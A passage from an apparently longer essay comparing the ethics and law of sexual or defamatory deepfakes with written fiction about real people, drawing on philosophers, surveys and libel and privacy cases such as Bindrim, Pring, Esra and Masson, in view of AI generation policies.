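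On the forum where deepfakes first spread, users requested videos of a chosen actress performing a chosen act. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, compare this to ordering toppings on a pizza. The videos joined one woman's face to another woman's body without either's consent. The figure on the screen had no will of its own and did whatever the maker specified. Rini and Cohen call this "virtual domination", an extreme form of sexual objectification aimed at a specific person. They expected the technology to progress from swapping faces to generating whole bodies that users could pose as they liked. A fully generated body may no longer involve the second woman, but it gives the maker even more control over how the first one appears.

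Every novelist has that sort of control over a character, and Rini and Cohen compare the composite figure to a fictional character. Someone who has a text model rewrite a sexual story about an ex-girlfriend until she does exactly what he wants is also turning a fantasy about a specific woman into something external, though the story lacks her face. Rini and Cohen observe that consumers of deepfakes care about seeing particular faces, which suggests that the face adds something, but they don't explain why domination would require one. Their account gives a reason to worry more about the image and some reason to worry about the story.

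Their paper also describes a harm that is more relevant to the senator. In a political legend that they think is almost certainly untrue, Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. An aide protested that nobody would believe it, and Johnson replied that he just wanted to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen imagine the same trick with a deepfake. Most people realise the video is fake, but comedians joke about it, hecklers turn up in pig costumes, and the politician has to hold a press conference to deny it. Even if everybody accepts the denial, the politician has been forced to say something that nobody should have to say. They call this "illocutionary harm", meaning harm to someone as a speaker.

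A labelled picture of the senator taking a bribe might do the same thing. But Johnson's trick doesn't need a realistic image, since it began as a spoken rumour. It also works only in public, so it cannot explain what is wrong with Öhman's unseen deepfake.

The evidence is better for other kinds of harm that don't depend on belief. In 2018 somebody circulated a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. Few people thought it was real, Mahr writes, but it set off a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Labeling the video as fake would have done little to protect her. Mahr argues that such videos are meant to humiliate and intimidate, and that their makers often don't much care whether anyone is fooled.

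*Indicting Deepfakes* (Centre for Free Expression, 2023) disputes the classification of deepfake pornography as sexual violence and proposes understanding it partly as sexual fantasy. It warns that the language of sexual violence has harmful effects of its own, including the surveillance and criminalisation of racialised and marginalised men and an ever wider concept of sex crime. These objections are mainly to policing and criminal law. They have less force against a refusal policy, because a company that declines to generate a picture doesn't prosecute anybody, but a company that reported its users to the police would have to answer them.

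### The face as part of the self

If gender and domination don't clearly separate images from prose, perhaps the face does. *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) builds on this idea. De Ruiter doesn't consider deepfakes wrong in themselves, since the same technology can give a voice back to someone who lost theirs to illness. Whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. De Ruiter regards the person's objection as the most distinctive of these factors.

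De Ruiter's argument begins with Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. Someone who makes an unwilling person perform in a video ignores that person's will. But Kant identified the person mainly with the mind, which leaves it unclear why misusing a picture of someone's face is so serious. De Ruiter therefore adds Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that we are our bodies more than we have them. We express ourselves through our faces and voices, and other people recognise us by them. Writers on the ethics of face transplants have made similar points, and de Ruiter quotes a surgeon who said that the human face "is you".

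De Ruiter derives from this a right to digital self-representation. Under this right, others may not manipulate digital data representing a person's face or voice to produce hyper-realistic footage that shows the person in ways they would object to. The right doesn't give people full control over how others represent them.

Written fiction differs from deepfakes because it uses no facial or vocal data, and caricature differs because it is not hyper-realistic. But de Ruiter contrasts deepfakes with books and cartoons whose characters don't correspond directly to real people. A story that puts a named private adult in a sexual scene is a harder case. Distinguishing it from a deepfake depends entirely on the claim that a person's face is more closely tied to the self than their name is.

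De Ruiter supports the claim with a journalist's interviews with women who had found themselves in deepfake pornography. One, Kate, said that a Photoshopped still can be obviously fake, but that seeing her own face move and react made her want to protest, "That's not me!" She also found the video "horribly believable", and another woman, Amy, feared that people might think it was her. A reliable label would ease those fears, but it wouldn't address the discomfort of a third woman, Tina, who said it felt "weird and gross" to see her face somewhere it shouldn't be.

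These women had all found out. De Ruiter holds that a deepfake would wrong its subject even if nobody else ever saw it, but in Öhman's case the subject doesn't see it either, so the shock of recognition can't explain any wrong. The remaining explanation is that the maker disregards A's will, and the writer of the story in the drawer may disregard it just as much.

The right also seems too strong when applied to politics. The senator would object to a photorealistic picture of the bribe, with or without a caption. Satire generally shows its targets in ways they dislike, so a right that depends on the subject's objection would let politicians veto any realistic satire of them. De Ruiter allows that deepfakes can be funny without harming the person in them, but the right would still need an explicit exception for criticism of the powerful.

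Story and Jenkins argue that people have a right that nobody tamper with their social identity, which is roughly who they are in the eyes of others. People need some say over this identity to manage their relationships. On their account, anyone who deliberately distributes an inaccurate representation of a person without consent violates the right if the inaccuracy is socially significant. A clip that puts Jim Carrey's face on Spider-Man in a dull scene does not violate it. The wrong is "pro tanto", which means that strong enough opposing reasons could still justify the act.

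A false rumour can change someone's social identity as effectively as a video, so the principle isn't limited to images. On their account, phenomenal immediacy only makes a violation worse, so the difference between image and prose is one of degree. They argue that tampering implies an intention to change how others see the subject, and that someone who keeps a deepfake private, as in Öhman's case, has no such intention. They conclude that making and watching one in private is worrying but may not be inherently wrong. It is worrying partly because the privacy rarely lasts, since most of the apps probably have a share button. The risk of sharing may matter more to an AI company than the philosophical point, because the company can't ensure that a picture stays on the user's computer, and so no real request meets Öhman's guarantee of privacy.

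### Consent to a sexual image

Benn disagrees with Story and Jenkins about private deepfakes, and argues from the case of real photographs. Agreeing to have sex does not mean agreeing to be recorded. Guests filmed by a hidden camera in a rented flat may have consented to everything they did together, but they did not consent to the film. Making an image can also be justified when the act it shows is not, since there can be good reasons to photograph a war crime. Benn infers that making a sexual image of someone requires separate consent. This requirement can still apply to a deepfake, even though there was no actual sex for its subject to agree to.

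A sexual deepfake can wrong its subject because the subject never agreed to the making of it, which more familiar objections about privacy and reputation miss. If the source pictures were public, the deepfake reveals nothing private. It also need not damage the subject's reputation, because it may show a kind of sex that carries no stigma.

The argument requires the deepfake to be an image of A, and Benn offers two ways it can be. The obvious one is that people can recognise A in it, but that isn't always enough. In an example Benn borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace what looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't mean to draw him, so the lines are not a picture of him.

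The other way is what Benn calls a "material connection", the causal link between a photograph and the person in front of the lens. This link holds even if the picture is blurred or shows only the person's feet. People value it for its own sake. The critic Susan Sontag thought we would prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to a glorious painted portrait. Benn argues that the connection survives editing, because nobody can draw a sharp line between an edited photograph and an unedited one. Phone filters, for example, now alter a picture before the user takes it. The connection does break at some point, and A probably has no claim if a maker uses a single pixel of A's skin colour in a picture of somebody else.

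A written story has no material connection to its subject, so Benn's account seems to separate it from a deepfake built on photographs. This distinction is harder to apply to newer systems, which can produce a picture of a well-known person from a typed name, without a photograph from the user. Benn leaves open, in a note, whether an intention to depict someone is enough without a photograph, but concludes that the argument can also explain objections to wholly synthetic pornography that is meant to make a person identifiable. If intention and recognisability are enough, though, a sexual story that names a private adult appears to meet those conditions too.

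Benn could instead insist on the material connection and trace it through the photographs in the model's training data. Benn notes that if the connection never breaks, everyone whose pictures helped train a model might be able to object to any pornography it produces, including pornography that looks nothing like them. That would be a strong argument against sexual image generation in general, but it would no longer explain the special grievance of the person whose face appears.

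The account fits the private adult much better than the senator, because people already accept that consent is essential in sexual matters. Benn suggests extending the argument to fake political speeches, and says it can explain why the politicians shown in them have reason to object. But a reason to object is weaker than a veto, and it is less obvious that a satirist needs a politician's consent than that a pornographer needs A's.

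### Authority over one's likeness

Kirkpatrick aims to explain why the unseen deepfake is wrong without relying on sex, gender or anyone finding out. He starts from what philosophers call a bare wronging, an act that wrongs someone without harming them. If a stranger enters your house while you are away, touches nothing and leaves no trace, you are no worse off, but the stranger has still wronged you. The same is true if someone promises never to photograph you, then secretly does so, and nobody ever finds out.

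Kirkpatrick draws on the philosopher David Owens to explain such cases. Many of our interests have nothing to do with rights. It is good for you if people like you, but they don't wrong you by disliking you. Owens argues that we also have "authority interests", or interests in having the power to permit or forbid certain things. For example, people care about being able to decide who enters their home, apart from any damage a visitor might do. A trespasser who damages nothing still overrides the owner's authority over the home.

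Kirkpatrick thinks people have a similar authority over their faces and voices, because these are the main means by which they act in public. He says everyone has an interest in "authorship", which means being the only source of the actions and performances that carry their identity. A deepfake uses a person's biometric features as raw material to make their face perform an act they never chose. Kirkpatrick calls this "algorithmic conscription" and argues that people have a right against it. On this view, the maker wrongs the person depicted as soon as the deepfake is made, and if that person later loses a job over it, that is a further wrong.

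Kirkpatrick tests the account on an accurate deepfake. A pornographic actor has made a scene that anyone can watch. A deepfaker films a body double repeating it frame by frame, then puts the actor's face on the double. The result is indistinguishable from the original. It conveys nothing false about the actor and reveals nothing the actor had not already made public. He thinks the deepfaker still wrongs the actor, and that accounts based on social identity or control of information cannot explain why.

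Kirkpatrick explains this by comparing a deepfake to a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A can write the cheque, B steals the chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for £50 and cashes it. B has received no more than A owed, and the cheque correctly states the debt. But only A had the authority to make that payment, and B took that authority. The forgery would be a wrong even if B died before reaching the bank. He argues that a deepfaker likewise forges a performance that the actor did not produce, even if its content is accurate.

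For the same reason, Kirkpatrick argues, a label doesn't cure the wrong. Someone who forges a signature has still committed forgery, even if they admit it or the bank notices the fake. A watermark may stop viewers from being misled, but it doesn't restore the authority that the maker took from the subject. Only the subject's permission can do that, so he doesn't object to authorised uses such as making a film star look younger.

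If this is right, the photorealistic picture of the private adult wrongs its subject with or without a caption, although the uncaptioned version may do more damage. The captioned picture of the senator also wrongs the senator.

The comparison with forgery is weakest when it is applied to labels. A forger who confesses has already made something intended to pass as a real cheque. Someone who prints a cheque with "SPECIMEN" across it, to show customers how to fill one in, has not forged anything, even if the signature looks authentic. A picture labelled from the start is more like the specimen than the confessed forgery. Kirkpatrick would reply that the wrong lies in using the person's face to generate the picture at all. That may be so, but then the claim that a label doesn't remove the wrong rests directly on the right against conscription, and the comparison with forgery doesn't support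 it.

Kirkpatrick also concedes that his argument won't persuade everyone. Some people see a private deepfake as a technological extension of a sexual fantasy and don't feel that it is wrong. He calls this an "intuition stalemate" and says his account is for those who already feel that it is wrong. His account therefore doesn't prove that private deepfakes are wrong.

### Depiction and simulation

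An authority over one's image could easily become absurdly broad. Kirkpatrick gives four examples of people who use somebody's image without permission but, in his view, don't wrong that person: a customer who shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger, a hobbyist who paints a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a public photograph, an animator who draws a crude and embarrassing caricature of a politician, and someone who has a sexual fantasy while looking at a yearbook photograph.

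Kirkpatrick argues that the portrait and the caricature are permissible because the artist depicts the subject, whereas a deepfake simulates them. A painting is shaped by the painter's perception and skill, so it remains the painter's statement about somebody. A deep-learning system processes the subject's biometric data and produces what looks like a performance by the subject. Kirkpatrick concludes that people have the authority to stop others from simulating their presence, but not from interpreting their public appearance. He considers the yearbook fantasy permissible for a different reason, which is that it uses the photograph only as a stimulus for private thought and creates no object outside the mind. This is also how he resolves Öhman's dilemma.

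The line between depiction and simulation depends on whether a human hand or an algorithm working on data about the subject produced the picture, and on whether the picture seems to be a comment on the subject or a performance by them. These two features usually occur together, but they separate if someone paints A in a sexual scene so realistically that people mistake the canvas for a photograph. Judged by how it was made, the painting is a depiction, so on Kirkpatrick's account it involves no bare wrong. But it looks exactly like the deepfake, and A would surely react to it the same way, as would A's employer.

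Kirkpatrick could say that the painting purports to be a performance by A and therefore counts as simulation. But he insists that the wrong of a deepfake does not depend on viewers mistaking it for reality, so it would be odd for the painting's status to depend on how it looks. He could also accept that the painting commits no bare wrong and object to it on other grounds, such as its sexual content. That answer is consistent, but it gives up the complaint that most people would probably want to make on A's behalf.

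An image generator creates the opposite problem. Suppose a user asks one for a crude cartoon of the senator with dollar signs for eyes. The animator's caricature was acceptable because the animator's skill produced it, but an algorithm draws this one, perhaps after training on thousands of photographs of the senator. Judged by how it was produced, the cartoon looks like conscription, so an AI company applying that test would have to refuse the most ordinary kind of political cartoon along with the realistic fakes. The company could draw the cartoon if appearance were the test instead, since it is plainly a comment. But realism would then be the deciding factor, which would make the painter's canvas unacceptable.

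The same problem arises in prose when a text model trained on the senator's letters and speeches produces new letters in the senator's style. Kirkpatrick's right, as he states it, doesn't apply here because it covers biometric identity, chiefly face and voice, but his reason for the right seems to apply. The letters attribute words to someone who did not choose them, and the system used that person's own output as raw material. His leading example of usurped authorship, a forged cheque, is also a written document.

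Written work therefore doesn't all belong in one category. A third-person story about the senator interprets its subject, much as a portrait does. A fabricated letter or quotation is presented as the senator's own act, so Kirkpatrick's reasoning about voice clones applies to it in roughly the same way. His account gives some support to refusing the news-style text with a made-up quotation while allowing the story marked as fiction, even though both are written.

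### Written fantasies and openly fake images

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel points out in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026) that American laws against pornographic deepfakes use words such as "forgeries" and "false", as if they dealt with lies. But the typical law also covers pictures that reasonable viewers can easily tell are fake. Jacob Noti-Victor, who reviewed a 2024 draft for the online law journal Jotwell, notes that a disclaimer is no defence under many of these laws. Defamation requires a false statement presented as fact, so it cannot explain why an openly fake picture should be illegal.

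Sobel borrows terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, calling a photograph an "index" of something that happened and a deepfake an "icon", which, like a drawing, resembles its subject without recording anything. A written description of an invented sexual scene doesn't record anything either. If an openly fake image and a written sexual fantasy about the same person are both offensive and neither makes a factual claim, what justifies banning only the image?

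The question matters because American law generally permits written fantasies about real people. Noti-Victor's example is Gilberto Valle, the New York police officer known as the "cannibal cop", who had gruesome online conversations about kidnapping, cooking and eating women he knew, including his wife. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap in 2013. The trial judge overturned that verdict, and in 2015 an appeals court agreed, because the evidence did not show that he had gone beyond fantasy. The case is slightly less useful for the comparison because the courts were deciding whether Valle had really agreed to commit a crime, and nobody had charged him simply for writing about real women. But the outcome still illustrates how much disturbing written fantasy about identifiable people the law tolerates.

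Benn's account suggests one reply. A face-swapped video records nothing its subject did, but it contains a trace of the subject's actual face, which a written fantasy lacks. Benn and Sobel can both be right, because a trace of a person is different from a record of an event. The reply is weaker for a picture generated from a typed description, where any trace of the subject comes through the training data.

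Sobel argues that these laws protect people against what Noti-Victor calls "offensive appropriation". They single out the most offensive uses of someone's identity, which are pornographic and manipulate a realistic visual likeness rather than just use a name. The Sobel (2024) draft describes the wrong as the outrageous use of images "per se". The published article argues that the laws are right to target such depictions because pornographic deepfakes cause harm whether or not they are true. But Sobel warns that laws restricting expression because it is outrageous are disfavoured, like bans on flag burning, and that courts will have to decide openly how far such laws may go. According to Noti-Victor, Sobel does not claim to have a doctrinal solution.

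This accurately describes what the laws do, but it only partly answers the question. Saying that the law covers realistic likenesses but not names restates the difference between the image and the writing without explaining why the likeness matters so much more. Noti-Victor suggests that visual realism may make the harm severe enough to justify a categorical ban, as courts have seemed to accept for doctored sexual images of children. That is partly a claim about how people experience such pictures, and Tina's reaction to seeing her own face is some evidence for it.

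Unlike a legislature, a company doesn't need a constitutional theory to have its model decline an outrageous request. It should still want a reason for treating like cases alike. If that reason is outrage, it matters whether people are more outraged by the image than by the story, and whether a label changes their minds.

### How people judge labelled fakes

Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace surveyed a representative sample of American adults in *Deepfake Privacy* (2021). Participants judged pornographic deepfakes made without consent to be extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. Non-pornographic deepfakes did seem substantially less wrong when they were labelled as fictional, or when they did not show defamatory conduct such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up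 study, people judged making and sharing a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as sharing a real intimate image without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

The pattern fits the two imagined subjects. Most of the perceived wrong to the senator seems to depend on viewers being misled, so a caption removes much of it. The perceived wrong to the private adult mostly does not seem to depend on deception, as de Ruiter, Benn and Kirkpatrick would all predict. Kirkpatrick's account has more trouble explaining the senator's case, because it implies that a label leaves the basic wrong in place whatever the picture shows. He could say that the remaining wrong is small when the content is not sexual, but neither the forged cheque nor the right against conscription explains why sexual content would be different.

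Newer surveys have mostly asked about sexual images. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and found that respondents considered making and sharing synthetic intimate images harmful, even though many knew little about the technology. About 2.2% said someone had done this to them, and 1.8% said they had done it to someone else. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine deepfakes of themselves. They strongly opposed the creation of one without consent, and opposed sharing it even more, especially if it showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought out such content.

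The opposition to creation alone gives some support to Öhman's guess about what most people would say. But people imagining a deepfake of themselves in ordinary life may reasonably expect it to leak, and in Öhman's case it cannot leak.

There is less evidence about written forms. Kugler and Pace report that people saw more harm in a defamatory deepfake than in a defamatory written story, and suggest this might justify heavier penalties for the deepfake. But a defamatory story presents a falsehood as fact, whereas readers of real person fiction know from the start that the author made it up.

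## When can written fiction wrong a real person?

Readers who know that a story is fiction still don't know which parts the author made up. A novelist might give a character a neighbour's real job, street and divorce, then invent an affair, and people who know the neighbour may believe the affair happened. In this way, written fiction can do some of the damage that people fear from realistic images.

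The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued in 1991 that basing fiction on actual people is often wrong because it harms them. True details can cause some of that harm. Suppose a woman tells a friend about an abortion, and the friend puts it in a story. Changing her name hides her from strangers, but not from the people whose opinion matters most to her. The friend has also betrayed a confidence, which is wrong even if no reader works out who she is. An ex-partner can include such secrets when he asks a text model for a story, and the model cannot verify how he learned them.

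False details do harm too, because the true ones make them more believable. The woman can't easily correct the false ones publicly, since denying the invented affair while staying silent about the abortion would seem to confirm the abortion.

The problem is worse in fiction that claims to be accurate. The philosopher James Harold (2003) distinguishes realistic works such as Shakespeare's *Henry V* from "accuracy aspiring" fiction, which claims to get major events right and sometimes to come close to what particular people really did or thought. Older novels about real people were often vaguer. Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Fiction Writing* describes how nineteenth-century writers would introduce a character as "Madame B—" from some dull village, and considers this more ethical and courteous than a modern portrait of an easily recognizable person.

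Some people go further and treat any use of another person's life in art as a matter of consent and privacy. The Ethics Centre's *Based on a true story* describes this view, which puts the subject's wishes above the author's artistic decisions. It would let politicians veto novels about themselves. De Ruiter's right to digital self-representation raises the same problem for satire.

Someone can also accept Ackerman's conclusion and still defend the novelist. If moral and artistic values can't be measured on a common scale, it may be rational to write a book that wrongs its subject. Otherwise, the argument goes, moral values always outweigh artistic ones, and much of what people write and admire is corrupt. Even if the writer's choice is reasonable, the person in the book still has a complaint. A user who wants a humiliating story about a colleague may have no artistic purpose to weigh against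 the colleague's complaint.

### Thoughts, motives and true details

Written fiction can say that a senator planned a bribe for months or despised the voters, which a photorealistic picture of the senator taking an envelope cannot show. Such claims are hard to refute. A flight record might prove that the senator was elsewhere when the picture was supposedly taken, but nothing comparable can disprove a private thought.

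A story can also include more accurate details than an image. An image generator can set the bribe in the senator's real office, but a story of a few thousand words can add the names of staff, a vote in March, a parent's illness and dozens of other true details. A reader who checks five of these and finds them correct has some reason to believe the bribe happened too.

However, access to someone's thoughts is also one of the clearest signs of fiction, because no reporter has it. If a paragraph describes what the senator felt as the money changed hands, most readers will realise that it is made up. A fake news report can convey the same contempt for voters through an invented quotation, which doesn't give readers that clue.

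### Libel in fiction

Libel is a false written statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. American public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This requirement protects journalists who make honest mistakes, but it does less for novelists, who know they have made things up. Their protection depends mainly on whether readers would take the fiction for fact.

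Paul Bindrim, a California psychologist, ran group therapy sessions called nude marathons. He told the novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell that she could not attend one if she planned to write about it in a novel. She said she didn't, and signed an agreement not to. Two months later she signed a contract with the publisher Doubleday for *Touching*, a novel that describes a nude encounter session led by a "Dr. Simon Herford". In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), the California Court of Appeal compares a passage from the novel with a transcript of Bindrim's tape. On the tape, Bindrim suggests to a minister that his wife attend, while in the novel Herford tells the minister in obscene terms to drag her there.

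Herford was a fat psychiatrist with long white hair, while Bindrim was clean-shaven with short hair. The court asked whether a reasonable reader would understand Herford to be Bindrim, actually behaving as described. It held that labeling the book a novel did not settle the question, and upheld the jury's verdict for Bindrim. Mitchell and Doubleday jointly owed him $50,000, and Doubleday owed another $25,000 in punitive damages.

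Bindrim recovered nothing for Mitchell's broken promise. The judges knew of no authority that lets a professional stop patients from reporting their own treatment, so Mitchell was free to describe what she had seen and was liable only for her inaccuracies. Ackerman's readers might object most to the way she got into the therapy session, but libel law gave Bindrim no remedy for that.

Presiding Justice Files dissented. He pointed out that Bindrim used his similarities to Herford to prove that the character was him, and the differences to prove that the portrayal was false. On that reasoning, any change a novelist makes to disguise someone can become evidence of libel. Files also thought it absurd to infer malice from the falsity of a book that purports to be fiction. In The National Law Journal, James Goodale warned that the case had jeopardised much future fiction, and reported that Doubleday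 had since sued Mitchell for delivering a libelous book. The test does not always favour the plaintiff. Filmsuits (2020) reproduces a decision in which another California court applied it to the film *Zoot Suit* and ruled against Bertha Aguilar, who had sued over a character called Bertha.

*Pring v. Penthouse* concerned a much less believable story, which *Penthouse* published in August 1979. In it, "Charlene", a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming at the Miss America contest, makes a man levitate by performing oral sex on him. Pring, the real Miss Wyoming of 1978, sued. According to KING-FM's *Miss Wyoming Wins Lawsuit Against Penthouse Magazine*, she won $26.5 million at trial, then the largest libel award on record.

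A federal appeals court overturned the award. In the opinion, which Midpage reproduces, the judges accepted the jury's finding that the story was about Pring. But they asked whether anyone could reasonably understand the offending passages as describing actual facts about her or actual events she took part in. A label such as "fiction" or "humor" did not settle that question. The court thought the story had no redeeming features, but it dismissed the case because nobody could believe that oral sex had made a man levitate.

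The dissenting judge replied that levitation is fantasy but oral sex is not, and that *Penthouse* should not escape liability for a claim about Pring's conduct by adding fantasy to it. This objection has some force because readers can dismiss the levitation and still think less of Pring. Someone writing a degrading sexual story about a named ex-girlfriend could try to meet the majority's test by adding an impossible event.

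In 1999, a Texas judge ordered the detention of a thirteen-year-old boy over a violent Halloween story he wrote for school. The *Dallas Observer* responded with a mock news report about a six-year-old girl jailed for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. It attributed invented quotes to two real officials, using their names. The judge, Darlene Whitten, was quoted as calling any implication of violence "reason enough for panic and overreaction", and the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, as saying that he had considered trying the girl as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits". Both officials sued. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, several readers believed the report, and a radio host and a university newspaper treated it as genuine.

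In *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004), available on FindLaw, the Texas Supreme Court awarded nothing to officials who had sued over a fictional newspaper article about them. The court asked whether a hypothetical reasonable reader could take the article as stating actual facts, and held that this question was not settled by the fact that some readers were deceived. The court's reasonable reader finishes the article and considers what kind of newspaper it is in. That reader would notice that the disciplinary record of the girl in the article included spraying a boy with pineapple juice, and that a religious group had the acronym GOOF. A disclaimer would have helped the newspaper's case, but would not necessarily have decided it.

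The officials had complained that many people read only the first few paragraphs, and they were probably right. But a rule designed to protect those readers would leave little room for deadpan satire. The Texas court was deciding who should pay for harm, whereas a company writing a refusal policy is trying to prevent it, so the company can still take hasty readers into account.

Marking a work as fiction helps most when its genre is obvious. In *Khodorkovskaya v. Gay* (D.C. Circuit, 2021), Inna Khodorkovskaya, the wife of a Russian oil executive, said a play had used her name and falsely depicted her as a prostitute and murderer. The court rejected her claims, reasoning that audiences know historical drama involves invention. This play also included a ghost drinking tea and Vladimir Putin reciting absurdist verse. But the court did not decide whether a fictional play could ever contain factual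 claims about a real person.

### *Esra* and *Mephisto*

These American cases depended on whether readers would believe something false. German law can also protect people from fiction that is too close to the truth.

The 2003 novel *Esra* describes a love affair between a writer and an actress. Its author drew on his own relationship with an actress who, like Esra, had won a film award and had a seriously ill daughter. She sued, as did her mother, who was the model for Esra's domineering mother, Lale. Lower courts banned the novel at the request of both women, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 13 June 2007* (2007) treated their claims differently, by five votes to three.

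The judges presumed that a text presented as a novel is fiction, even if readers can recognise the people who inspired its characters. Nobody has a right to stop a novelist from using them as inspiration for a character. But courts still have to look at the text itself, because a publisher cannot protect a factual report by calling it a novel, and the usual disclaimer about coincidental resemblances does not prove that a text is fictional.

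They then set out a sliding scale, under which a portrayal intrudes more seriously on a person's rights the more closely it resembles them. The author must also fictionalise more as the subject becomes more intimate. Sexuality and other parts of the intimate sphere receive especially strong protection.

The mother was recognisable as Lale, a very unpleasant character, but the court did not think this was enough for a ban. The novel tells much of Lale's story as rumour or somebody else's account, and does not present all of it as fact. The court sent the mother's claim back for reconsideration but upheld the former partner's ban. The novel describes sex with Esra from the viewpoint of a narrator whom readers could easily identify as the author, and the court held that the former partner did not have to put up with people wondering whether it had really happened. It also considered the account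 of her daughter's illness a sufficient reason for the ban.

The *Esra* case is almost the reverse of *Bindrim*. Mitchell was liable for departing from what happened in the session, whereas Biller might have avoided a ban on *Esra* by departing further from his own life. Libel law protects reputation from falsehood, while the German right of personality also protects intimacy, which accurate details can injure more than invented ones. Under the *Esra* ruling, prose can therefore wrong someone without deceiving anybody, as Benn finds sexual deepfakes can.

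The same court had considered the novel *Mephisto* in 1971. Klaus Mann based its main character, Hendrik Höfgen, on the actor Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died, his adopted son obtained a ban on a West German edition, and the Constitutional Court let it stand, largely leaving the civil courts to balance artistic freedom against personality rights. In *Esra* it examined the balance itself because banning a novel is a serious step, and it adopted arguments from a *Mephisto* dissent about judging novels by artistic standards.

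*Esra* gave more protection to art in that respect, but it also made clear that people don't need to be famous to complain. Many readers could recognise Gründgens because he was well known, whereas the former partner needed only to show that a circle of acquaintances would recognise her. The judges reasoned that requiring wider recognition would protect only celebrities, even though being recognised by acquaintances can be especially harmful.

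Two of the dissenting justices, Hohmann-Dennhardt and Gaier, thought the majority had kept too much of the *Mephisto* ruling. They argued that a sex scene in a novel gives readers no basis for concluding that it records anyone's actual sex life. But readers will connect the scene with a recognisable person however much the author has changed it, so they thought the majority's test would force an author either to make the character unrecognisable or to leave out the sex. They doubted that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* would pass. The majority answered that authors could still write about intimate relations if they did not invite readers to connect those relations with particular people.

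The dissent is persuasive about novelists who write from their own lives, since disguising everyone they know may ruin the book. It is less persuasive about someone who asks a text model for a sexual story about a named neighbour, because that user can usually remove the name and keep the rest of the story.

Some recognisable portraits are still allowed under the scale. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court later declined to hear complaints about a play based on the killing of a 14-year-old girl and about an autobiographical novel whose teachers resembled two real ones.

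### Real person fiction

Novelists often disguise the people they write about, but fans who write real person fiction use their subjects' names openly. The subjects are usually celebrities, and the stories are often erotic. Popova's *Reading out of context* describes how writers rearrange what they know about a celebrity into many stories, some of them contradictory. Many writers say they "compartmentalise", treating the character as separate from the private person. Fans disagree about where that boundary lies, and a scandal involving the celebrity can make it harder to maintain.

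By convention, writers in these communities tag their stories so that readers know what to expect, and add disclaimers saying that the events are invented. Some also post a popular notice asking anyone who found the story by searching for their own name, or the name of someone they know, to hit the back button. Disclaimers only prevent misunderstanding, but writers who post this notice show some concern for how it feels to find oneself in such a story.

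Popova compared these stories with pornographic deepfakes on two websites. The deepfakes did not refer to the celebrity's personality or events in their life, and most kept the voice of the porn performer whose body they used. Real person fiction, by contrast, could develop characters and explore their imagined inner lives. Someone who objects mainly to objectification, as Rini and Cohen do, may therefore prefer the stories because they give their subjects a personality, but someone more concerned about intrusion may find them worse because the writer invents what a real person thinks and wants during sex.

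The two groups' norms were surprisingly alike. Some prolific deepfake makers put the word "fake" in a watermark. Others used titles such as "Not Emma Watson", and did so more often on an outside hosting site, where strangers might come across the videos. Popova concludes that the makers were trying to keep their work within the community. But Popova studied what the material meant to its makers and set aside whether celebrities might legitimately see it as a violation, so the research can't show that labels or tags make either practice acceptable to the people depicted.

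Realistic images seem riskier than written stories once they leave the fan community. Popova thinks people are relatively unlikely to mistake a written story for a factual account. *This is a deepfake!* (Li and Pang, 2025) describes how fans responded to a video that appeared to show a Thai actress kissing a man. They replaced her face with her manager's to suggest that the video was fake. The parody was affectionate, but hostile users later used images from it to mock the manager and attack the actress. Li and Pang contrast such believable parody with memes and GIFs, which people quickly recognise by their style.

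These norms also apply poorly to someone using a text model in private. The user may have no community to enforce them, although the model could add a disclaimer itself. And when the story is about a private adult, there is no public persona for the writer to treat as separate from the real person.

### Invented quotations

The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson gave the journalist Janet Malcolm more than 40 hours of taped interviews. In her *New Yorker* article, she quoted him as comparing himself to an "intellectual gigolo" whose senior colleagues enjoyed his company but would not be seen with him in public. The phrase was not on the tapes, where Masson said he was too junior for important analysts "to be caught dead with". A reviewer of the book version found Masson arrogant and self-serving, and stressed that his own words revealed this, not Malcolm's description of him.

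In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that readers generally take quotation marks to mean that the speaker used almost exactly those words. A made-up quotation can damage someone's reputation by attributing a false factual claim to them, or by suggesting a trait or attitude they don't have. A lower court had protected altered quotations that were rational interpretations of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court rejected that protection because a writer who uses quotation marks claims to be reporting the speaker's words, not interpreting them.

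An altered quotation is legally false only if the alteration materially changes its meaning. The justices held that a jury could find such a change in five of the six disputed passages. They did not decide whether Malcolm had invented anything. She said that some quotations came from untaped conversations, and the court assumed Masson's version was true only to decide whether he should get a trial.

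A writer can also wrong someone by inventing a whole interview. In *BVerfGE 34, 269* (1973), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after an illustrated weekly printed an interview she had never given.

However, invented words do not always mislead. The justices in *Masson* accepted that readers may not take quotations literally in a work that acknowledges it is docudrama or historical fiction. In the film *American Hustle*, a character attributes a false scientific claim to a real writer, Paul Brodeur. According to *You Can't Be Serious*, a California court ruled that the line was "not reasonably susceptible of a defamatory meaning". A fabricated quotation is dangerous when readers have no reason to doubt it, because, like a cloned voice, it makes the subject appear to discredit themselves.

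### The marked story and the fake news item

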